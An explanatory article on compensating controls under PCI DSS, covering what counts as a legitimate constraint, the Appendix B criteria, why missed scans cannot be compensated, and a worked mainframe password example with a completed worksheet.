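# Compensating controls in PCI DSS and other security standards, and their use by AI developers

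## What is a compensating control, and how does payment-card compliance work?

A compensating control is a safeguard that an organization substitutes for one a security rule requires, when it has a legitimate, documented reason why it cannot follow the rule as written. The substitute must address the same risk, and if an assessor finds it sufficient, the rule counts as met. The term is well established in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), the security rules that the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) writes for businesses that handle card data. Companies that develop AI models face a similar problem when a safeguard that their own safety policies require is not ready in time.

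Suppose a chain of shops has tills that report to an old server that handles card numbers, and someone discovers a flaw in the server's software that lets an intruder take control of it remotely. PCI DSS requires the chain to address such vulnerabilities, which normally means installing the vendor's update. The vendor has not released one, and the chain cannot rewrite the software itself. So it moves the server to a separate segment of its network, away from the office computers. It allows connections to the vulnerable interface only from the tills' network addresses, and it runs an intrusion-detection system over all traffic to that interface. The chain documents why it could not install an update and how these measures make up for that. An assessor tests the measures and records the requirement as met. The chain receives the same overall rating as a competitor whose vendor supplied the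 update promptly, although the flaw is still in its software.

The shops are fictional, but their combination of measures comes from Appendix B of PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), where it is an example of a possible compensating control. Under the appendix, an organization may consider a compensating control when it cannot meet a requirement "explicitly as stated" because of "legitimate and documented technical or business constraints", and when other controls have sufficiently mitigated the resulting risk. Both conditions must hold, so a chain that could install the update but would rather not does not qualify, however well it guards the server, and one that cannot install it still fails the requirement if it has no substitute. Appendix B also contains criteria for how strong the substitute must be.

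Organizations often use compensating controls for a legacy system or process that they cannot update, Lauren Holloway, the council's director of data security standards, said in an interview that PCI SSC published in July 2022. Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report*, which draws on assessments by the telecom company's security staff, gives more specific examples: a mainframe application without adequate password controls, software past its end of life that the owner could not upgrade in time, and security settings that interfered with a critical business application.

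### Who writes, enforces and tests the rules

PCI SSC writes the standard but does not enforce it. HCL Software's *The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)*, a vendor's product documentation, names American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa among the council's founding members. These card brands and the acquirers decide who has to comply and who has to prove it. An acquirer is the bank that processes a merchant's card payments, and it must follow the brands' rules on its merchants' compliance. If a merchant does not comply, the card companies might fine the acquirer or restrict the merchant, according to HCL Software. Enforcement therefore works through contracts, so a non-compliant merchant answers first to its bank, and a public regulator need not be involved.

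A Qualified Security Assessor (QSA), who works for a firm that PCI SSC has approved, does the testing. The assessor examines evidence such as configuration files and logs, observes people and systems at work, and interviews staff. The assessor then records a finding for every requirement in a Report on Compliance (ROC), and a much shorter Attestation of Compliance states the overall outcome. Gathering the evidence can take more than a month, as AudienceView's *Attestation of Compliance for Report on Compliance* (2026) shows. An assessor from the firm Prescient Security gathered evidence on AudienceView, a Toronto company that hosts ticketing websites, from 4 February to 12 March 2026 and dated the report the next day.

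Many smaller merchants assess themselves by filling in a questionnaire. The broadest is PCI SSC's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Merchants and Attestation of Compliance* (2024), for merchants who qualify for self-assessment but fit none of the narrower forms. An online shop that accepts card data on its own website might use it. The methods are again examination, observation and interview, but the merchant carries them out, so it can end up judging its own compensating control. In an FAQ answer, PCI SSC (2012) recommended that organizations contact a QSA for help evaluating any compensating controls.

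Regardless of who did the testing, the organization submits the paperwork to its acquirer or the card brand, or to the customers who asked for it if the organization is a service provider. It then fixes whatever is not in place and sends an updated report. PCI SSC does not regard a requirement as in place if the control is unfinished or scheduled for a later date, so the shop chain could not have passed by promising to install the update when it arrived.

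### The parts of a requirement

PCI DSS has twelve principal requirements, from network security controls (Requirement 1) to organizational policies (Requirement 12). Each has numbered sub-requirements that follow a common layout. Requirement 1.1.2 is short enough to examine in full.

Requirement 1.1.2 states that roles and responsibilities for the activities in Requirement 1 are "documented, assigned, and understood". Under its testing procedure, the assessor examines the documents that describe and assign the roles, then interviews the people who hold them to verify that the assignments match the documents and that the staff understand them. A guidance column explains the purpose: without a formal assignment, staff may not know their duties and critical work may not happen. The requirement also has an objective, or intended outcome, which is that every day-to-day responsibility has someone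 to carry it out and that staff are accountable for keeping the work going successfully.

An organization that follows the defined approach, which means meeting requirements as written, must satisfy each requirement's text and any notes on when it applies, but need not follow the guidance. The objective, whose full name is the Customized Approach Objective, is binding only under the customized approach. This is a separate route for organizations that choose to design their own control even though no constraint prevents them from meeting the requirement as written.

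An assessor judges a compensating control by what the requirement was for, because the organization has already conceded that it does not meet the requirement's text. PCI SSC directs readers to the objective for that intent, or to the purpose if the requirement has no objective. An ordinary assessment can treat both as background, and both are less precise than the text. An assessor can check "documented, assigned, and understood" in an afternoon by reading documents and interviewing a few people, while "accountable" leaves more room for argument.

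### The possible findings

On the self-assessment form, the merchant chooses one of five responses for each requirement. The last column below shows how each response affects the overall rating.

| Response | When the merchant selects it | Effect on the overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| In Place | Testing is complete and the merchant meets every element as stated | Counts towards "Compliant" |
| In Place with CCW | Testing is complete and the merchant meets the requirement with the help of a compensating control | Counts towards "Compliant" |
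| Not Applicable | The requirement does not apply, and the merchant has confirmed this | Counts towards "Compliant" |
| Not Tested | The merchant left the requirement out of the assessment altogether | Makes the assessment a partial one |
| Not in Place | Some or all elements are unmet, unfinished or in need of more testing | "Non-Compliant", unless a law is the obstacle |

The Compensating Controls Worksheet (CCW), found in Appendix C of the standard, is the form on which the organization describes its constraint and its substitute control. The organization must complete one for each requirement it meets with a compensating control.

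The exception for legal obstacles is narrow and works differently. It applies only if meeting a requirement would break a law or regulation, not a contract. The finding for that requirement stays "Not in Place", and the organization's overall rating becomes "Compliant but with Legal exception". This is a little odd, because an organization that can't meet a requirement because of old software is rated simply compliant if it has an acceptable substitute.

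PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 Report on Compliance Template* has four possible findings, with no separate "In Place with CCW". If the organization used a compensating control, the assessor marks the requirement "In Place", answers yes to a separate question about compensating controls, identifies the part of the requirement concerned and attaches the worksheet.

How much outsiders learn about a compensating control depends on which document they receive. An acquirer that receives the full report also receives the worksheet, because PCI SSC requires organizations to include compensating controls in what they submit. A service provider's customers usually see less. PCI SSC lists the full report among the documents that a company may want to protect as sensitive, and expects service providers to share only the attestation. The attestation form has one row for each principal requirement, with a column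 to tick if a compensating control was used anywhere within it. AudienceView's attestation lists dozens of sub-requirements that did not apply to the company, each with a reason, because the form requires one. For a compensating control, the form requires only the tick. A customer could therefore learn that a supplier used a compensating control somewhere in Requirement 6, which covers secure systems and software, but not which rule it replaced or what the supplier did instead.

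### How the option developed

Compensating controls have been part of PCI DSS since version 1.0, according to Verizon. The council has since adopted stricter language on how organizations and assessors must review, document and validate each control in every annual assessment. By July 2009, the standard included a worksheet with a completed example, and version 1.2.1 corrected the example's wording.

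Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, released in March 2022, introduced the customized approach, which lets sufficiently capable organizations meet an objective with controls of their own design. Ground Labs' *The Customized Approach means you can avoid some controls* reports that PCI SSC considered removing compensating controls while drafting this version, because it thought customized controls could serve the same purpose. Ground Labs is a software vendor, so its account of the council's deliberations is second-hand. In the final version, PCI SSC kept compensating controls for organizations that follow the defined approach and ruled them out under the customized one.

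Version 4.0 also made explicit that a compensating control cannot make up for a task that an organization failed to do in the past, such as a check that was due two quarters ago. Holloway called this a clarification and said that the council had never intended such a use. The new version at first had a separate finding for such lapses, "In Place with Remediation". In *The New Approach To Reporting*, council directors Cumberland and Holloway gave as examples a missed quarterly vulnerability scan and security patches not applied within 30 days. PCI SSC removed the finding from the self-assessment form in December 2022, and the current attestation for assessor-led reports does not have it either.

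The current version of the standard is v4.0.1, which PCI SSC published in June 2024. Version 4.0 expired at the end of that year. Work on a successor to v4.0.1 has begun, but PCI SSC has not yet published one. Its *Request for Comments* invites feedback on v4.0.1 from 3 June to 20 July 2026. In June 2026, PCI SSC also released guidance, with completed examples, on compensating controls and the customized approach, two options that it described as "often misunderstood". Such guidance cannot replace or extend a requirement in v4.0.1.

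### Compliant without following the rule

Without the option of a compensating control, the shop chain would have to switch off the server or accept a rating of "Non-Compliant" until its vendor acted. It would get that rating whether it had isolated the server or left it open to the whole network, so the rating would give it no reason to isolate the server. Verizon called compensating controls "an important safety valve" and took them as a sign that the standard exists to help organizations control risk, not to make them all use the same methods.

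When compensating controls are allowed, an organization can be "compliant" without doing what the rules say. An assessor can check whether a server has the latest update, but has to judge whether a network segment, an address filter and a monitoring system together offset a missing one. PCI SSC warns that a given compensating control will not be effective in all environments. Verizon acknowledged that one assessor might accept a control that another would reject, and that assessors had no public collection of past cases to compare with. The organization being assessed, which wants a favorable answer, designs the substitute and usually writes the case for it.

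In Verizon's experience, a compensating control rarely takes less time and effort than meeting the original requirement, so it thought the temptation to substitute one was weaker than it looks. This is the impression of a company whose business includes assessments, and Verizon gave no figures on effort to support it. It also fits an organization that truly cannot patch a server, and so has no choice to make, better than one that finds patching merely inconvenient and has a strong reason to look for a substitute that takes less work.

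## What must an organization show before a substitute is accepted?

An organization must first convince an assessor that a constraint prevents it from following the requirement; inconvenience alone is not supposed to be enough. The substitute must then satisfy every criterion in Appendix B of PCI DSS. These criteria take up about a page, with two short examples and few definitions, so much depends on how the assessor interprets them.

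### What counts as a constraint

The constraint must be a technical or business one, and it must be "legitimate and documented". The glossary in PCI SSC's standard does not explain these words, and its entry for compensating controls only refers readers to the appendices. "Technical or business" excludes very little, since almost any reason a company might give is one or the other.

In its June 2026 announcement of new guidance, PCI SSC warned that an assessor may be unable to validate a control if its documentation is incomplete. It expects the documents to justify the control "without relying on undocumented context", so an IT manager's spoken explanation would not be enough.

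Most disputes are likely to be about whether a constraint is "legitimate". *All About INFI*, a set of PCI SSC training slides on version 4.0 by O'Connor and Bloomfield, states that business convenience "to please the customers" is not a constraint and that poor planning is not a valid reason for a compensating control. A hotel that keeps card numbers in readable form because regular guests dislike repeating them fails this test, but one whose booking software cannot encrypt the numbers might pass, at least until it could reasonably have replaced the software.

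The slides illustrate the idea with a fictitious rule that staff must cycle to and from work five days a week to limit air pollution. A company that provides a shuttle bus in bad weather is "In Place with Compensating Control", but an employee who rides a quad bike instead of cycling has not met the rule. The employee had no obstacle to cycling, whereas the company knew that bad weather was an obstacle and arranged an alternative. O'Connor and Bloomfield call compensating controls "proactive" because they involve this kind of preparation.

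**Legacy systems.** Old systems are the typical case, but they do not give an organization a permanent excuse. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Are operating systems that are no longer supported by the vendor non-compliant*, an FAQ answer from June 2013, covers operating systems for which security updates may no longer exist. An organization cannot install updates that do not exist, but it can usually replace the operating system, and the council regards an upgrade as the eventual solution. The council therefore accepts compensating controls as "a temporary solution only" and expects an active migration plan. The answer is still in the council's *All FAQs*, which has entries as recent as August 2026.

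The council gave no maximum period, so an assessor has to decide whether a migration plan in its fifth year is still active. Verizon thought compensating controls were rarely permanent, but it expected the constraints on some old systems, such as a legacy mainframe application without adequate password controls, to change little from year to year.

**Vendor contracts.** Some vendors forbid customers to change systems that the vendor maintains. In Verizon's example, an organization cannot install additional software on a system because the vendor would then end its service and support. Verizon counted such restrictions among the technical constraints behind the compensating controls it studied. The exception for legal obstacles does not cover them, because Cumberland and Holloway excluded contracts from it. The case is harder when an organization signs or renews such a contract after PCI DSS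 already applies to it. The contract still prevents the change, but an assessor could reasonably call that poor planning because the organization knew the rules when it agreed.

Appendix B does not mention cost. In Verizon's view, expense alone does not justify a compensating control, but being unable to pay for the required safeguard might. On this reading, a small charity that cannot raise the money for encryption hardware might pass, but a profitable retailer that considers the hardware overpriced would fail. The distinction makes sense because nearly every requirement costs something, so an exemption for expense would cover most of the standard. It is hard to apply, however, because nearly all organizations could cut some other spending, and Verizon did not suggest how an assessor should tell whether an organization cannot pay or would rather spend the money elsewhere. Assessors evidently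 accept some claims of this kind, since financial or resource restrictions were among the most common business constraints in Verizon's data.

An organization can miss a deadline because of a constraint or because of carelessness, and the two look alike afterwards. Suppose a vendor releases a critical security update on 1 March and the shop chain has 30 days to install it. The chain tests the update on 5 March, finds that it stops the tills from working, and isolates the server while the vendor repairs the update. The chain has then dealt with a known constraint before the deadline. If instead nobody at the chain notices the update until May, the chain has no constraint to document, because nothing prevented it from installing the update on time.

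Verizon gives software past its end of life as an example of a constraint, but vendors usually announce end-of-life dates well in advance, so an assessor who strictly applied O'Connor and Bloomfield's exclusion of poor planning would reject many of these cases. The slides do not explain how much foresight an organization must show. An assessor might ask when the organization learned of the date, what it did next and what went wrong, but this is a matter of individual judgement.

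A constraint justifies a compensating control only for the systems it affects. In an interview with PCI SSC, Lauren Holloway described using a compensating control for one type of server that could not meet an anti-malware requirement, while other servers met the same requirement as written. Verizon wrote that organizations must also recheck every constraint each year and discontinue the compensating control if the constraint no longer holds. The shop chain's constraint ends once the vendor has released a working update and the chain has had time to install it.

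### Intent, rigor and a similar level of defense

Under the first criterion in Appendix B of PCI DSS, a compensating control must "meet the intent and rigor" of the original requirement. A safeguard against a different risk does not meet the intent, however good it is. For example, if a rule requires employees to cycle to work in order to limit pollution, riding a quad bike does not meet its intent, even if it gets the employee to work on time.

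A substitute must match the rigor of the original requirement as well as its intent. For example, PCI DSS requires organizations to review the configurations of their network security controls at least once every six months. An assessor should reject a substitute that reviews the same settings every two years, because it has the same intent but is less rigorous. Rigor is harder to compare when the substitute is a different kind of safeguard. It is hard to say, for instance, whether continuous monitoring by software is more or less rigorous than a careful review by a person twice a year.

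A requirement's intent also depends on how broadly someone describes it. The purpose of encrypting an administrator's password could be "to keep intruders out of administrator accounts" or "to stop anyone from reading the password as it crosses the network". Many more substitutes would satisfy the broad description than the narrow one. For most requirements, the official objective provides a standard description, but the worksheet also allows the organization to identify a different objective that its own control meets. An assessor who accepts a broad description makes the substitute much easier to justify, even before examining the technology.

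The substitute must also provide "a similar level of defense", so that it "sufficiently offsets the risk" that the requirement was designed to defend against. If the shop chain left the vulnerable server open to every computer in its offices and only asked staff to report anything odd, it would address the right risk but fail this criterion, because the defense would be much weaker than an update.

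The standard is less clear about how much protection the substitute must provide. "Similar" does not mean "equal", and the shuttle bus in O'Connor and Bloomfield's example presumably pollutes more than the bicycles it replaces. Verizon was stricter, writing that compensating controls must deliver "the same or higher standard of protection". For the customized approach, PCI SSC itself expects controls to "meet or exceed" the security of the original requirement. Read literally, the standard allows slightly less protection when a constraint prevents an organization from meeting the original requirement, but not when the organization chose to design its own control. That would be a sensible concession to organizations that have no choice, but the council may not have intended it, and an assessor who follows Verizon's reading would not allow it.

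### "Above and beyond" other requirements

A compensating control must be "above and beyond" the other PCI DSS requirements, so complying with those requirements is not enough. Otherwise, an organization could ignore one requirement by citing its compliance with the rest, then do the same with the next. PCI SSC describes PCI DSS as a minimum set of requirements, and an organization that removes one safeguard and adds nothing falls below that minimum.

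Appendix B divides the criterion into three rules:

- An organization cannot use an existing requirement as a compensating control if PCI DSS already requires it for the item under review.
- It may use an existing requirement that applies to another area but not to this item.
- It may combine existing requirements with new controls.

The standard's example of an unacceptable substitute concerns administrators' passwords. When an administrator logs in over a network instead of at a directly connected screen and keyboard, PCI DSS requires the system to encrypt the password in transit so that an intruder who can observe the traffic cannot read it. Suppose a company has an old system that cannot do this. The company proposes instead to lock accounts after repeated failed logins and to accept only complex passwords.

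PCI SSC rejects this for two reasons, either of which would be enough. First, the protections address a different risk. Lockout and complexity make a password harder to guess, but an intruder who has read it from the network can log in at the first attempt, so the lockout never takes effect, and a complex password is as easy to copy as a simple one. Second, PCI DSS already requires both protections for passwords, so the company would be offering nothing beyond what it must already do.

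A better proposal would have to address interception. The company might carry the administrators' traffic over a separate cable that connects only two machines in a locked room. This example is not from the standard, and an assessor might still find the measure insufficient, but it would make the password harder to intercept.

The example of an acceptable substitute is the shop chain's combination of segmentation, an address filter and intrusion detection. Each measure makes up for a weakness in the others. Segmentation keeps most of the company's computers away from the server, and the filter blocks any remaining device that has no reason to connect. The filter has to admit the tills, so an intruder who takes control of one can still get through. The company therefore also monitors the traffic that the filter allows.

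PCI SSC calls for all three measures together. It says a compensating control "could consist of" them, which does not guarantee that the control will be accepted. Whether the combination works also depends on the type of flaw. A filter on the network interface would do little to stop an intruder who could exploit the flaw by getting an employee to open a malicious file on the server itself.

Even in this example, an assessor has to decide what goes "above and beyond". Requirement 1 already obliges organizations to install and maintain network security controls, so a company cannot take credit for every filter it has. This filter is more specific because it protects one vulnerable interface and admits only the devices that need it. Nearly all of the companies in Verizon's data already segmented their networks, mainly to reduce the number of systems that an assessor had to examine. If the shop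 chain had isolated the server for that reason years before anyone discovered the flaw, the segmentation would still reduce the risk, but it would not be a response to the missing update. Appendix B does not require every part of a compensating control to be new, so an assessor would have to decide whether the filter and the monitoring added enough.

In its answer on unsupported operating systems, the PCI Security Standards Council is stricter about a similar combination of measures: active monitoring of logs and network traffic, a whitelist that lets only authenticated system files run, and isolation from other systems and networks. These measures can contribute to a compensating control, but the council wrote that they "alone would not provide sufficient mitigation". This is probably because the shop chain has one known flaw and expects an update for it, whereas an unsupported operating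 system may acquire new flaws that nobody will fix. The council therefore suggested regular, exhaustive reviews to identify every known exploit for the system. The organization would use the results to keep its system configurations, anti-virus software, intrusion detection and firewall rules up to date for as long as the old system runs.

### Added risk, now and in the future

A compensating control must "address the additional risk imposed by not adhering to the PCI DSS requirement". This overlaps with the need for a similar level of defense, since a control that fully offset the original risk would seem to have dealt with the additional risk already. The criterion is more useful as an instruction to look for less obvious consequences of not meeting the requirement. If an old system sends an administrator's password unencrypted, an intruder who reads it might be able to log in to that system.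 If the administrator uses the same password elsewhere, the intruder can also get into newer systems that do encrypt passwords. A substitute that protected only the old system would not address the risk to the newer ones.

Verizon read the criterion more broadly and wanted the analysis to include risks that the substitute itself introduces. For example, if the shop chain's intrusion-detection system keeps copies of the traffic it inspects, and some of that traffic contains card numbers, an intruder would have a second place to steal them from. Appendix B refers only to the risk from not following the requirement, so an assessor who kept strictly to its wording might not ask about this. Verizon's reading is safer, but almost any new equipment brings some risk, so the assessor has to decide which risks are serious enough to matter.

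The last criterion is that a compensating control must "address the requirement currently and in the future". This excludes a substitute that the organization has only planned or ordered, as well as one that works on the day of the assessment and then becomes less effective. The organization must have processes to keep the control effective. For example, a technician who installs a new till at the shop chain has to add its address to the list used by the filter in front of the server, and under pressure might allow the whole network segment instead. The chain needs a process that would catch this. An assessor can confirm that such a process exists, but has to predict whether staff will follow it for another year.

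### Why a compensating control cannot cure a missed scan

The last criterion in Appendix B also bars organizations from using a compensating control to make up for past omissions, a rule that version 4.0 made explicit. External vulnerability scans are the usual example. Requirement 11.3.2 says that an outside company approved by PCI SSC must scan an organization's systems for weaknesses at least once every three months, which the standard defines as every 90 to 92 days. The organization must resolve the vulnerabilities and have the systems rescanned as needed.

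Suppose an online shop obtained scans in January and April, forgot the one due in July and resumed in October. When its assessor arrives in November, the shop wants to show that its firewall and monitoring were strong enough over the summer to make up for the missing scan.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can a compensating control be used for requirements with a periodic or defined frequency* rules out compensating controls for periodic tasks that an organization did not perform on time. The organization cannot perform the task retroactively or backdate a later one to cover the gap. If a shop misses its July scan, for example, its October scan cannot show which weaknesses were present in July, or whether an intruder used one of them in August. The council gives the same answer for a critical update not installed within 30 days and for a missed six-monthly review of network security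 controls.

Steve Maxwell of the security firm TrustedSec dated this answer to March 2024 and wrote that assessors had been asking the question for several years. In *Lapse of Control*, Maxwell (2024) explained that a compensating control does not seem appropriate once all the safeguards are back in place, because there is no longer anything to compensate for.

Not everyone in the industry has followed this reasoning. SecureTrust's *Clarifying Quarterly External Scans*, an undated article from a compliance company, advised clients with a scanning failure to discuss a compensating control with their assessor and suggested documenting the mitigating controls "in-place at the time of the missing scans". A serious argument for this advice is that if the shop really did block every attack over the summer, its customers were no worse off for the missing scan, and a rule about risk should arguably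 take that into account.

The shop's argument fails regardless of its firewall, because nothing had prevented the shop from arranging the scan and so it had no constraint. Also, a scan is meant to find weaknesses that the organization does not know about, and a firewall log cannot show what the July scan would have found.

Holloway's explanation of the rule is a little less strict than the council's "No". She described improper use as cases where the organization did not perform the task "and no action was taken at that time to address it". This suggests she might have treated an organization differently if it had known in June that it could not be scanned in July and had arranged an alternative. That would also fit O'Connor and Bloomfield's description of compensating controls as proactive. An organization that noticed the gap only in November could not benefit from this distinction.

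The shop does not necessarily fail its assessment. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, an assessor can still find the requirement in place if the shop has corrected the problem and successfully performed the scan since. The assessor also needs assurance on four points:

- The shop has a repeatable, documented process for the scans.
- It missed the scan because of an exceptional circumstance.
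- It has fixed whatever caused the exception.
- It has added steps to prevent a recurrence.

"Poor security practices and recurring failures" do not count as exceptional. Forgetting a scan probably does not either, but a fire at the office might. Maxwell pointed out that the council left assessors to decide whether a lapse is exceptional or egregious.

In the slides, O'Connor and Bloomfield made the same distinction with their cyclist, who gets a puncture, misses a day and then buys a repair kit. They would have recorded this lapse under "Items Noted For Improvement" (the INFI of their title), not as a compensating control. The puncture was unforeseen and the cyclist has dealt with its cause, but the repair kit does not make up for the journey already missed.

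The outcome therefore depends on the problem with the quarterly scan. The table combines the rules in the standard, the FAQ answers already discussed, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*, which explains what a passing scan is.

| What happened | What follows |
|---|---|
| The scan found flaws. The shop fixed them, and a rescan in the same period confirmed it. | The shop can meet the requirement without a compensating control, even if newly discovered flaws mean that no single report is clean. |
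| The scan found flaws, and the shop left them unfixed from one period to the next. | The shop has not met the requirement. |
| The scan failed because a server facing the internet has an unsupported operating system. | The shop may be able to use a compensating control, under the rules of the scanning program. |
| The scan was late, but the shop noticed promptly, found the cause, scanned as soon as possible and documented all of this under an existing process. | The shop is not automatically non-compliant. |
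| The shop missed the scan through oversight or mismanagement. | The shop has not met the requirement. It must document its process, restore the schedule and show at least one scan performed on schedule. |
| This is the shop's first assessment against the requirement, and it has a scan only for the latest three months. | The shop can meet the requirement if it also has documented policies and procedures for future scans. |

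A compensating control is possible only in the case where the shop had the scan done but has a continuing problem it cannot yet remove.

### Can anyone measure a "similar level of defense"?

PCI SSC provides no numerical pass mark for compensating controls. Appendix B contains no unit of defense, formula or threshold for "similar" or "sufficiently". By contrast, an external scan generally fails if it finds a vulnerability with a score of 4.0 or higher on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scale from 0 to 10.

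A true measurement would compare the chance that an intruder succeeds when the organization follows the requirement with the chance when it uses the substitute. For the shop chain, installing the update would bring the chance of an attack through that flaw close to zero. With the substitute, the chance depends on whether an intruder can first take over a till, whether the detection system recognizes the attack and whether anyone responds in time. The chain has no data to estimate how likely each of these is for its own server. The vulnerability score does not provide these estimates either, because its base value describes the flaw, which isolating the server does not change.

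An organization can meet the original requirement and still be at risk. For example, if it has 30 days to install a critical update, it can leave its server exposed for most of that time. A substitute introduced on the second day might protect the server better than the requirement does during the first month, but worse after that. Appendix B does not specify the period over which an assessor should compare the two.

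An assessor can measure parts of the comparison by counting the devices that could reach the server before and after the chain installed the filter, or by checking whether the monitoring system raises an alarm during a simulated attack. These results show whether each measure works, but not how many blocked devices make up for one missing update.

An assessor can reason about how an attack might happen instead of relying on a measurement. The assessor identifies what the original requirement would have prevented, then looks for the part of the substitute that prevents or detects the same thing. Both of the standard's examples follow this pattern. Password lockout fails because it does nothing about interception. The three network measures are more convincing because they limit who can reach the flaw and monitor those who still can. This method is good for exposing a substitute that doesn't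 address the risk at all, but less helpful for deciding which of two substitutes addresses it better.

The rest depends on the assessor's professional judgement, and the standard gives more advice on that for sampling than for compensating controls. When assessors choose a sample of systems to test, PCI SSC requires them to use professional judgement and to gather enough evidence for "a reasonable basis for their opinion". For compensating controls, it requires them to "thoroughly evaluate" whether the substitute adequately addresses the risk. A reasoned opinion is probably the most that assessors can be asked to give.

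Worked examples could make assessors' opinions more consistent. PCI SSC developed its June 2026 guidance with industry groups, including its Global Executive Assessor Roundtable, and the guidance contains completed examples that assessors can compare with a proposed control. It does not provide the public collection of past cases that Verizon said was missing in 2015. The examples show what a good submission looks like, but an assessor with a borderline submission would learn more from real cases that other assessors had rejected.

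## How does an assessor validate a compensating control?

The organization describes on a worksheet what it has done instead of following the requirement. The assessor checks whether the description is true, decides whether the substitute is good enough, and records the result in the Report on Compliance. They repeat this every year. The assessor can usually verify the description by examining settings and testing the control, but deciding whether the substitute is good enough is harder.

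In January 2026, a mail-order company buys a smaller rival and inherits a mainframe that stores card numbers. The mainframe's login program accepts only six-character passwords and ignores capitalization. The company plans to move the rival's orders to a new system by March 2028. Its next assessment is in November 2026.

### What the company loses with six characters

In Requirement 8.3.6, PCI SSC requires passwords to have at least 12 characters, or eight if the system does not support 12, and to include both letters and digits. The mainframe does not meet even the eight-character minimum, and it would also have failed the seven-character minimum that applied before 31 March 2025.

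Each character can be one of 26 letters or 10 digits, so there are 36⁶ possible six-character passwords. The rule that a password must mix letters and digits removes about a seventh of them. The table shows how long an attacker would need to try every combination for one account, either at the login screen or on their own computer.

| Length | Combinations | At the login screen, with lockout | On the attacker's own computer |
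|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36⁶, about 2.2 billion | About 12,400 years | About 2 seconds |
| 8 | 36⁸, about 2.8 trillion | About 16 million years | About 47 minutes |
| 12 | 36¹², about 4.7 quintillion | About 27 trillion years | About 150 years |

The login-screen figures follow from Requirement 8.3.4. A system must lock an account after at most 10 failed attempts and keep it locked for at least 30 minutes, or until the user confirms their identity. An attacker who waits out every lock can make 480 attempts a day.

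The last column describes an offline attack. Computers normally store passwords in a scrambled form that nobody can easily reverse, but an attacker who steals the password file can scramble guesses in the same way and look for a match. The lockout doesn't stop this because the attacker never uses the login screen. The figures assume a billion guesses per second, a round number chosen for illustration. The real speed depends on the attacker's hardware and on how the mainframe scrambles its passwords.

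The login-screen figures are too optimistic because they are based on random passwords and a single account. An attacker who knows that staff tend to choose passwords such as "order1" can try the ten most likely ones on every account in the company. Even so, shorter passwords mainly reduce the company's protection against offline guessing.

The stated objective of Requirement 8.3.6 is that nobody should be able to confirm a guessed password by brute force, online or offline. An eight-character password would satisfy the requirement on an old machine, but in this example an offline attack would crack it in less than an hour. The assessor therefore has to choose whether to compare the substitute with an eight-character password or with the objective. The company could argue that the substitute only needs to make up the difference between six characters and eight, a factor of 1,296. An assessor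 who starts from the objective would expect the substitute to deal with a stolen password file, however long the passwords are.

### What can count as a substitute

The company first proposes to rely on its account lockout, which slows down guessing at the login screen. This cannot count as a compensating control because PCI DSS already requires lockout for passwords. A stricter lockout, say after three attempts, would go beyond the requirement, but it would add protection only at the login screen, not against a stolen file.

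Next, the company proposes multi-factor authentication, which requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a hardware token. A thief who has worked out a password still cannot log in. But PCI SSC already requires multi-factor authentication, with a few exceptions, for anyone who connects over a network to the cardholder data environment, the group of systems that handle card data. The mainframe is one of those systems, so the company cannot count the token its staff already use to log in as a compensating control.

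A company could count a second multi-factor login as a compensating control. The notes to Requirement 8.4.2 let a company apply multi-factor login either at the entrance to the cardholder data environment or at the individual systems inside, so a company that has it at the entrance and adds it at the mainframe is doing more than PCI DSS requires. Counting the second login seems a fair reading of Appendix B, which lets organizations use an existing requirement where it does not otherwise apply, though the appendix has no example of this kind. Two passwords would not qualify, because PCI SSC does not regard the same kind of proof used twice as multi-factor.

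Adding a token to the mainframe login would let the company stop making users change their passwords every 90 days. PCI DSS requires those changes only where a password is the sole proof of identity, and even then not if the system continuously analyzes the security of accounts. Without the changes, a cracked password could remain valid indefinitely. In an FAQ answer on alternative password rules, PCI SSC warned organizations to treat the alternatives as a complete set rather than take one recommendation in isolation. The company would do well to keep the 90-day changes.

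The old login program cannot read a token code, so the company puts a separate gateway server in front of the mainframe. Staff log in to the gateway with a 12-character password and a token, and the gateway then connects them to the mainframe, which accepts connections only from the gateway. The company keeps its existing login at the entrance to the cardholder data environment and places the gateway behind it, because a multi-factor login at the entrance would be the one that PCI DSS already requires.

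This design still has a gap. An employee who steals the password file can crack a colleague's password in seconds, log in to the gateway with their own credentials, and then enter the colleague's name and password at the mainframe. The gateway therefore has to enter the user's mainframe ID itself and prevent the user from changing it. The company also sets an alarm that goes off if anyone copies the password file.

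Together, these measures could plausibly pass. A stolen mainframe password is of little use to someone who cannot get through the gateway, or who can get through only under their own name. But the attacker can still confirm a guess offline, so the company has not literally met the objective of Requirement 8.3.6. The worksheet has a place to state the different objective that the company has met.

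### The completed worksheet

The Appendix C worksheet has a heading for the requirement and six numbered fields. The company and its assessor might complete it like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement number and definition | 8.3.6: passwords have at least 12 characters, or eight if the system does not support 12, and contain letters and digits. |
| 1. Constraints | The login program keeps passwords in a six-character field that 40 other programs also read. Its supplier closed in 2011. A longer field would mean rewriting all 40 programs, which the company will retire by March 2028. |
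| 2. Definition of compensating controls | The mainframe accepts logins only from one gateway. Staff log in to the gateway with a 12-character password and a hardware token, in addition to the multi-factor login at the entrance to the cardholder data environment. The gateway enters each user's mainframe ID. An alarm alerts the security team if anyone copies the password file. |
| 3. Objective of the original control | Nobody can confirm a guessed password by brute force, online or offline. |
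| 3. Objective met by the compensating control | Nobody can use a guessed or cracked mainframe password to gain access to another person's account. |
| 4. Identified risk | Anyone who copies the password file can recover every password in it within seconds or minutes. Staff may use the same password elsewhere. |
| 5. Validation | The assessor tried to bypass the gateway, to log in without a token and to log in as another user, and examined gateway logs from January and November 2026. |
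| 6. Maintenance | The network manager approves every change to the gateway's rules. The security team tries to bypass the gateway each month and keeps the results. |

The organization is responsible for defining the control, but who writes the worksheet varies. In SecureTrust's *Compensating Control Requirements for PCI* (2021), an assessor describes writing it with the client and reports that some assessors write it alone. The assessor usually fills in the validation field. If the mainframe also stored its passwords without strong cryptography, it would fail Requirement 8.3.2 too, and the company would have to complete a second worksheet for the same gateway.

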